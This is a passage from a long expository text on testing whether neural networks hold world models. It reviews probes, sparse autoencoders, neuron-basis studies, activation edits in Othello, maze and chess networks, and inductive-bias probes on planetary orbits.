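The main experiment closed that gap. It tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for the whole variable part of the input, at every layer, and had GPT-OSS itself produce the answer. With roles suited to each task, its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

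They could also edit single pairings by subtracting one product and adding another. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the filler 3 with 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object's role to the subject's, and GPT-OSS then rewrote the sentence as if the economists had been polite. Over 31 kinds of edit, the intended answer appeared 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Editing the word's own position was nearly enough to change a filler, but changing a role worked much less well unless they edited the later words too. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread the record of structure over many positions, and a dictionary that describes one position at a time could easily miss it.

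A formula with enough freedom might still be storing "C in third place" as one indivisible unit. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting the formula, then tested it on them. If pairings were indivisible, the formula could place the withheld letters correctly only by chance. Three withheld letters can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

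This is the best evidence so far that language models represent more than a list of features, but it comes from narrow tasks, and the researchers supplied the roles. The method also doesn't show how a network builds these products. A network may bind only the combinations that appeared in its training data. McCoy and colleagues describe earlier networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often failed when it was the object.

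This is the structure of the input. A model that binds "polite" to "economists" has recorded what a sentence states about economists. To have a model of a town, it would also have to combine such records into a representation that matches how the streets connect.

### Features arranged in a circle

The entries in a dictionary are directions, and the angles between them can hold information that the labels leave out. In the discussion of probes, one taxi network stored the junctions as the corners of a square and the other stored them as four switches. A dictionary for either network could have one entry for each junction, with the same labels. But if b is the average of the four points, the square network's entries are 90 degrees apart for neighbouring junctions and 180 degrees apart for opposite ones, so the angles reflect the street plan. In the switch network, every pair of entries is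 109.5 degrees apart.

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found arrangements of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar dictionary entries from each model and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. The days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months, but no single entry represented either circle.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether such shapes affect a model's behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To shift the model's answer from one day to another, they replaced its activations with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between the two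 days, and recorded the probability of each answer.

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answers strayed from the pattern the model produces when nobody interferes (lower is more natural):

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
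|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

Another test looked for something closer to a map. The model read a random walk through a grid of 25 arbitrary words and had to predict the next word. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to its activations and found that moving along one axis of the sheet changed the column of the predicted words but not the row. They found similar behaviour in a small video network that predicts a car's movement in a valley. When they moved along the fitted curve, the car in the predicted pictures climbed smoothly, whereas along the straight line it blurred and then jumped to the end.

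Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, object that fitting a smooth curve assumes the model represents something between the days. Layer 28 is also close to the output, where one would expect activations to resemble answers. Gupta et al. instead moved activations around the circle in layer 2 of the same model, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Equal steps had very unequal effects, with the output changing little near each day and abruptly between days. The model behaved as if it had seven separate states arranged in a circle.

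Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that early hours shift a day's activations towards the day before, and late hours towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations gathered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

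Seven separate states for the days of the week, in the right order, can still be a relational match, since a model of a town with four junctions doesn't need a state halfway between A and B. But the order may have come from the way people write about weekdays. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues, also from 2026, in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but did not use the circle for the calculation.

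### Cutting a whole into pieces

An autoencoder can make continuous quantities look like separate states, the reverse of the error that curve-fitting can produce. In the square network, the centre of the town is at (2, 2) and each junction lies one unit north or south of it and one unit east or west. A dictionary with entries for north, south, east and west can rebuild any junction exactly using two entries at strength 1, which adds a penalty of 2λ to the loss. A dictionary with one entry per junction is just as exact but uses a single entry at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour four junction detectors, even though this network stores two coordinates.

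The effect grows with the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and λ is 0.1:

| Dictionary | Average squared error | Average penalty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 entries at right angles, two used at a time | 0 | 0.1273 | 0.1273 |
| 12 evenly spaced entries, nearest one used | 0.0225 | 0.0989 | 0.1214 |
| 24 evenly spaced entries, nearest one used | 0.0057 | 0.0997 | 0.1054 |

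The formula has no penalty for extra dictionary entries, so 24 entries score better than 12, and 100 would score better still. An investigator who labelled the 24 entries would report a separate detector for each hour, even though the network represents the time of day as a single continuous variable.

*Feature splitting* is the division of one dictionary entry into several finer ones in a larger dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), one entry in the smaller dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three entries for different varieties of it. Splitting can reveal real distinctions, but it also means that the number of features found in a network depends partly on the chosen dictionary size. A count of features is therefore weak evidence about how the network is organised.

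A more basic worry is that the features may not result from training. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible features from networks with random weights. As with probes, an investigator should use a control by training a second dictionary on an untrained copy of the network and comparing the two dictionaries.

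### Back to single neurons

Some researchers would avoid these problems by studying the network's own neurons. Neurons fell out of favour because many respond to several unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the field misread the evidence. In the best-known example, an image network seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped discover that example, now says that no later neuron does so. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function.

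He also trained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. A single neuron that covered many kinds of car in a small version split into neurons for particular kinds in a larger one. Splitting can therefore happen in the network as well as in the dictionary. Unlike the dictionary's splits, these came from the network's own training, and the network computes with them.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions of neurons, written by AI agents, were enough to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

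Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John the evangelist). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features.

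*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for every token is not much use to a reader, even if each neuron is clear.

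The choice between neurons and dictionary entries matters less than it may seem for the question of world models. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in *Part 2* as adding one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron is therefore also a trigger paired with a direction, and a complete set of clearly labelled neurons would still be a list of parts. Its advantage is that the parts are the model's own units, not ones produced by a second network.

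### Which criteria need connections

A dictionary alone can provide evidence of decodability if its entries detect the states of the domain better than entries from an untrained copy of the model do. It can also provide evidence for part of relational match, because the angles between entries may reflect fixed relations, such as which junctions are neighbours. It cannot show transitions, because it describes the activations at one moment. To show them, an investigator has to add a record of which entries at one step lead to which at the next, for example that the entry for A, followed by "on", leads to the entry for B.

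A model uses a feature only if that feature connects to later processing. A more recent article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes pairs of features that can have similar labels and are active on the same text, but feed entirely different later features, so that only one of the pair affects the output. Ranking the later features that each one feeds distinguished similar-looking features and made a language model modestly better at predicting which would change the output.

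Connections alone don't establish the other three criteria (success dependence, offline use and reuse), since even the table of twelve taxi routes connects each trip to its answer. But connections do give the investigator a prediction to test. If the entry for the street B–C feeds four routes, removing it should change all four. Each of the three criteria requires the investigator to make such a change and observe what the system does.

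## Changing activations to see whether the structure is used

A probe or a dictionary can find an accurate structure in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To find out whether later layers depend on that structure, an investigator has to change the activations that encode it during a run and check whether the network's answers change to match the altered structure.

### How to make an edit

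Suppose the taxi network has the square layout, in which the activations are (3, 3) when the taxi is at B and (1, 3) when it is at C. An experiment on it could go like this:

1. Choose a direction. Subtracting the average activations for B from those for C gives v = (−2, 0). The weights of a probe can also supply a direction.
2. Write down what the supposed model predicts, including which answers should stay the same.
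3. Pause the run at the chosen layer and replace the activations z with z + s × v, where s is the strength of the edit. At s = 1 the internal taxi moves from B to C.
4. Let the remaining layers run and record the output.
5. Repeat with no edit, with edits of the same length in random directions, and with edits along directions for other real features.

The random edits test whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. They are a weak control because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the network uses, so a random edit often does very little. Edits along the directions of other real features are a stronger control.

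If the edit turns "free" into "fee", the network uses something about the junction. But two unconnected detectors, one linking B to "free" and the other linking C to "fee", would give the same result. A more demanding test continues the log after the edit:

| Moves after the edit | Answer if the taxi is at B | Answer if the edit puts it at C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Free | Fee |
| on | Fee (at C) | Fee (at D) |
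| back | Free (at A) | Free (at B) |
| on, on | Fee (at D) | Free (at A) |
| back, back | Fee (at D) | Free (at A) |

If the network uses the streets, the edit should change three of these answers and leave two the same. An edit that only made the word "fee" more likely would produce wrong answers in the last three rows.

An even more demanding test is to gradually worsen the match between the structure and what it represents, and see whether performance falls with it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe this link between similarity and success. A single edit cannot show it, however well the edit works. System 2 showed this pattern when its list lost first one street and then two.

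### A network that learned Othello

The best-studied case is a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

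Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model discussed above.) The network learned to predict the next move from a list of square names, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no other information about the board or the two colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

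Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then fitted a probe for each square to read whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer, not much better than the rate of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, against 26 per cent for the untrained network. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because a probe that powerful might have computed the board state from a compressed record of the moves.

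Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes on the last layer then classified 99.5 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 74 per cent for the colour labels. Mitchell found this much more convincing, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to refute it.

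The labels matter because a linear probe cannot multiply. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 for Black to move and −1 for White, then the colour of a disc is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. The colours were therefore recoverable, but not by a linear probe. A failed probe may only mean that the investigator looked for the wrong variable.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. It compared the probes with a summary of the moves that records only whether each square has been played, by whom and how long ago. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

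### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues changed one disc on it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, let the network continue, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on that board. They counted as errors any legal moves missing from the top predictions and any illegal moves among them.

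A correct response to an edit involves more than changing one answer. Suppose four adjacent squares in a row of an Othello board contain, in order, nothing, two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. The player can move into the empty square because that traps the two discs. If an edit gives the player the disc beside the empty square, the row no longer makes this move legal. If it gives the player the other disc instead, the move stays legal because one disc is still trapped. Each disc also lies in a column and on diagonals, where changing its owner may make other moves legal or illegal.

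| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards give the strongest evidence, because no sequence of legal moves produces them and a table of remembered games would have no entry for them. Nanda and colleagues also used a much simpler edit. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream, and this worked as well as the step-by-step adjustment.

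These main figures compare an edit with no edit, not with a random edit. That would be a serious weakness if the network only gave yes-or-no answers, but a random edit is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for one particular altered board. The result is good evidence that the network uses the relations between squares, since one change to the board produces nearly all the changes in legal moves that should follow.

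There is less evidence on success dependence. An edit that makes the internal board wrong worsens the network's predictions for the real game by roughly the 2.7 errors that separate the two boards. A graded test would make one square wrong, then two, then three, and score the predictions against the real board each time. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) changed several squares at once, and errors stayed near zero, but it scored the predictions against the altered board. It also tried every combination of ten strengths in each test case, which makes it easier to find an edit that works.

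Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how the model organises the board. Ordinary probes need 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and those could be 192 unrelated detectors. Their probe instead gives each square one list of numbers and each label another, and combines the two with the tensor product that McCoy and colleagues used for sentences. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half as many weights as ordinary probes, and its lists for the squares showed the board's rows and columns. Some of that layout may not come from training, though, because Li and colleagues got a jumbled version of the same grid when they plotted the weights of probes for an untrained network.

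### Does the network represent moves as well as positions?

Relational match requires transitions as well as states, and a board position is only a state. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can detect which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those squares, the network mostly predicted moves as if that disc had not changed colour. Judged against a board with that disc unflipped, its predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

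The network has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. Nanda and colleagues point out that playing through the game move by move would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied what happens inside the network when a move breaks the rules of the game. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could identify whether a player had used an occupied square, trapped nothing or moved out of turn. The size of the jump in activations from one move to the next also partly distinguished legal from illegal moves, without any labels. The jump was larger for a random illegal move than for a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Cao and colleagues did not edit these signals, so it is not yet known whether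 the network uses them.

The training games also matter, so evidence of a board model in one Othello network doesn't show that every Othello network has one. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 140,000 games between expert players, and its top prediction was illegal 5 per cent of the time. As Cao and colleagues recount, Keyon Vafa and others found that a network trained on such games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

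### Many local rules

In 2024 some of Nanda's students analyzed the network, as Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. They found that it seems to work out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. For example, one neuron treats B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played A4. This rule ignores who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to correct it in later layers. It also does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The students called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general method.

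Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

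Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns, since a move can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where only that pattern made the move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules suggest, but in most cases the move kept a fair amount of its probability, so the trees are missing some of the mechanism.

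These rules don't seem to show that the network lacks a model of the board, because the trees test whether particular squares are "mine", "yours" or "empty". Singh and colleagues got similarly good trees when they used the network's internal board in place of the real one. Many of the rules therefore seem to take the internal board as their input, and they do the job that the route-finding procedure does in System 2. If that procedure were replaced with twelve separate ones, each checking the list of streets for a single trip, deleting a street from the list would still change all four trips that depend on it.

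When someone edits the board encoded in the network's activations, in most cases the network stops predicting the moves that were legal before the edit. It would keep predicting them if it used local rules that went straight from the list of moves to the legal next moves, without a board model.

Late in the game, the network may find some moves without using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct next moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board might be enough. Yet editing the internal board still worked at this stage, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network apparently has more than one way to find a move, and changes to the internal board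 can still override the shortcut.

The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the network has learned the general law of Othello. The network stores many versions of the trapping rule for different places, whereas a programmer would write the rule once and apply it everywhere. Some repetition is unavoidable, because a transformer has to check every square in the same pass. Still, Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions with many special corrections. She doubts that the network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. None of the six criteria requires a model to be compact, but a network with a separate rule for every place may well have gaps that a general rule would not.

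### Other models and other versions of the game

The original Othello network was small and trained only on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing language model architectures on the same games, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent, or between 22 and 37 per cent for models trained on expert games. Models pretrained on language often did worse than those trained from scratch.

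Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, the similarities ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. The researchers consider the results much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

That is hard to accept, because they did not edit any activations, and the alignment compares models with one another, not with the board. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, their top prediction was still illegal between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate representation of the board.

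High similarity after alignment also needs a baseline. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) rotated one shuffled set of probe directions to fit another as closely as possible and still got a similarity of 0.68. Yuan and Søgaard do not compare their scores with such a baseline.

Chawla and colleagues trained each network on both ordinary Othello and an altered version. In some altered versions, a move flipped only the outermost trapped discs, and in others it removed trapped discs from the board. They then edited the network's representation of the board in the altered game using probes fitted to ordinary Othello, and this worked nearly as well as using probes fitted to the altered game. In another version, the rules stayed the same but each square had a new name. The probe directions for the two sets of names had a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98.

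The networks therefore seem to use the same kind of board for both games and apply different rules to it. If they had only a separate set of rules for each game, with no shared board, the success of the borrowed probes would be hard to explain.

### Mazes and chess

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of the connections between neighbouring cells in a maze, with a semicolon after each connection, followed by a start and a target. The transformers had to write out the path. The two that the researchers studied solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes.

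In the first layer, attention copies both ends of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. A sparse autoencoder trained on this layer's output found entries for individual connections. This is expected because the text lists the connections, and a model of connections given in the text is not *learned* as defined earlier. Editing the entries was more informative, because when Spies and colleagues switched one on or off, the network could choose a path as if it were in a different maze, much as System 2 does when its list gains or loses a street.

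Switching connections on worked better than switching them off, possibly because the text still names a connection after it is switched off, so later layers can recover it. The networks could handle more connections than they were trained on when the researchers switched the extra ones on directly, but failed when the text listed the same connections. A network can therefore fail on a long description because it has trouble turning the text into a map, even if it could use that map.

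An earlier study of maze networks tried to edit connections with linear probes and failed. Spies and colleagues think the edits failed because a probe's single direction would disturb two entries at once. In one of their networks, each connection involves both an entry that marks semicolons in general and an entry for that particular connection.

The ranking of the tools is reversed for chess. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar edited the internal board of a chess-playing transformer and judged success by the probability the model gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and edits based on sparse autoencoders 41 per cent. If an edit fails with one tool, the investigator should try another before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.

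The chess networks in Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) learned from records of real games and represent the players' skill as well as the board. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he reports that a simple edit restored much of the playing ability that a network had lost when games began with random moves. This improvement is not evidence that the network's success depends on how well its internal board matches the real one, because the edit raised its estimate of the players' skill, which led it to imitate stronger players, and did not make its internal board more accurate.

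### From countries to capitals

Board games and mazes have exact rules, so it is easy to say what an edit should do. Facts in ordinary language are harder to test. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the vector that turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing. They found similar additions in models with between 124 million and 176 billion weights, and for other tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense. The layers that transform what is already at a token position usually do the adding.

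A vector for capitals can also work outside a quiz format. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) added one to the language model GPT-J while it continued ordinary sentences. The model then mentioned Ulaanbaatar when continuing a sentence about visiting Mongolia, and Minsk when continuing one about Belarus.

One vector gives a different correct answer for each country, so it does more than a detector for China could. But it might only trigger a lookup of the capital, with later layers retrieving each capital from a separate store. An investigator could distinguish this from a connected model of countries by changing one country's capital inside the language model, then asking where its parliament meets and where foreign embassies are. If those answers also changed to the new city, the language model would be using the fact in more than one place.

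Williams reports that the edit failed in 37 per cent of cases. The model may have found the capital by another method in those cases, or the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong layer.

### How edits mislead

Some edits work only because they are too large. In the square layout, moving the taxi from B to C changes the activations from (3, 3) to (1, 3). An edit five times as large would move them to (−7, 3), which no log produces. The later layers were not trained on such a point, so an output of "fee" would be weak evidence of how they handle a taxi at C.

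The right strength for an edit can also vary within a single network. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess network had to become exponentially weaker as the input grew longer for its outputs to keep making sense. Chawla and colleagues warn that their method, which edits all eight layers, may be too strong.

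An investigator can guard against this by trying several strengths and checking that the edited activations resemble those for real taxis at C. She can also copy the activations from a log that actually ends at C, as Qin and colleagues did with names in family trees. The unreachable Othello boards are different because each square is in a familiar state, even though the whole position is impossible. The network's sensible response to them is some evidence that it has a world model.

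Other edits fail because the network has a backup. Suppose a network contains both the list of four streets and the table of twelve routes. Deleting a street from the list may change nothing, because the table still supplies the old route. Researchers have also seen later parts of a language model compensate for an edit to an earlier part, which they call the *Hydra effect*. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it occurs in the Othello network. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, unless the investigator has found the likely backups and switched them off too.

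A structure may also be easy to read at one layer and hard to change there. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at a single layer, a probe on the next layer sometimes detected the original disc again. They had edited only the activations at the latest move, and attention brought back information about the real game from the activations at earlier moves. Their later definition of a world model allows it to be spread over the activations at all positions, so an edit at one position may change only part of it. In the Othello experiment, the edit worked best when repeated at five layers in a row, and Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

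The closer repeated edits come to the output, the more likely the researcher is simply inserting the answer. This is a minor worry in Othello, because the edit concerns the disc on one square while the predictions that change concern other squares. It is a bigger worry in the spatial experiment by Tehenan and colleagues, where the edited relation was the answer.

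## Testing whether one internal model serves new tasks

Most of the experiments described so far edited a network's internal board or maze and tested for effects on the task the network had trained for. They could show that the structure mattered for that task, but not that the network could use it for anything else. The criteria of offline use and reuse across tasks require this wider use, and they are the hardest for a stored set of rules to meet.

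In the town with four junctions, a table of twelve routes covers every trip when all the streets are open. But each of the four streets can be open or closed, so covering all 16 possible towns takes 192 entries. Each further street doubles the number of possible towns, so twenty streets would make more than a million. No table of routes, however long, contains the answer to a different kind of question, such as which junction lies opposite B. A list of streets is enough to work out all these answers, even if the questions are new.

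A good test therefore sets a task that was absent from training and that the supposed structure is enough to solve. Any likely shortcut should lead to a different answer, which is what Tolman hoped for when he blocked his rats' usual route. Suppose the taxi network has learned to predict "fee" or "free", and an investigator now teaches it to name the junction opposite the taxi. Her examples cover taxis at A (answer C), B (answer D) and C (answer A). She then tests it on a taxi at D:

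| What the network carries over | Its answer for D |
|---|---|
| The streets, so that "opposite" means two moves on | B |
| Only whether a junction has a fee | A, the same as for C |
| Which junctions come next in the logs | A or C |
| Four separate junction detectors | No basis for an answer |

Only the first network is right. If her examples had covered all four junctions, the network could have learned four separate answers, and its success would have shown only that it could tell the junctions apart.

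### What a network extrapolates by

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general procedure, the *inductive-bias probe*. A network's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to pick up when the examples fit many patterns. The probe relies on *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network further on a small new dataset. For a domain with a limited number of states, it works like this:

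1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Two scores summarise the comparison:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = P(different predictions | different states)

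In the town, a network that extrapolates by junction always gives two logs the same label if they end at the same junction. It gives two different junctions different labels half the time, because the labels are random. A network that has kept only the fee also gives logs ending at the same junction the same label, but it never gives different labels to A and B or to C and D. It gives different labels to the other four pairs half the time, so its second score is 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3 instead of 1/2. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

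Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on a walker that moves along a line of up to five positions. Networks did well on short lines and worse on longer ones. With five positions, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting positions and 0.68 for distinguishing them.

In Othello, the transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The model scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while a copy that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game apparently made the network less likely to tell boards apart on a new task.

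This seems to be because the network groups Othello boards by the moves they permit. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the transformer distinguished such pairs less well (0.46) than pairs that allowed different moves (0.63). Four other network designs showed the same gap. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

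Probes and edits suggest that a similar network does use a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues could read nearly every square from that network, and editing the squares changed its moves as the rules require. A network can evidently use a board to choose moves and still rely on something coarser when it extrapolates from a hundred examples of a new task.

Pretraining helped a great deal on a different kind of new task. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge whether the board held more black or white discs. The transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. What it had learned from the games was therefore useful for a new question about the board, even if it fell short of a complete representation of the board.

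### Orbits without gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. If it had learned Newton's law of gravitation in the process, it should need only a few examples to learn to compute the force between two bodies, which grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them.

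It did not learn to do so. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, among them:

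- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a control, to check that Newton's law could be recovered, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor. The same search found the law from the predictor's output all five times.

They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contained plenty of physics. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still fail to apply it.

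### Does fine-tuning test the old structure or build a new one?

Fine-tuning changes the network under study, so a bad result could mean either that the structure was never there or that fine-tuning destroyed it.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found signs that fine-tuning destroys some of what the network has learned. A linear probe on the unaltered network recovered Newton's inverse-square pattern in unfamiliar systems, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had lost quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas above rather well, since the three without a distance term contain only a mass.

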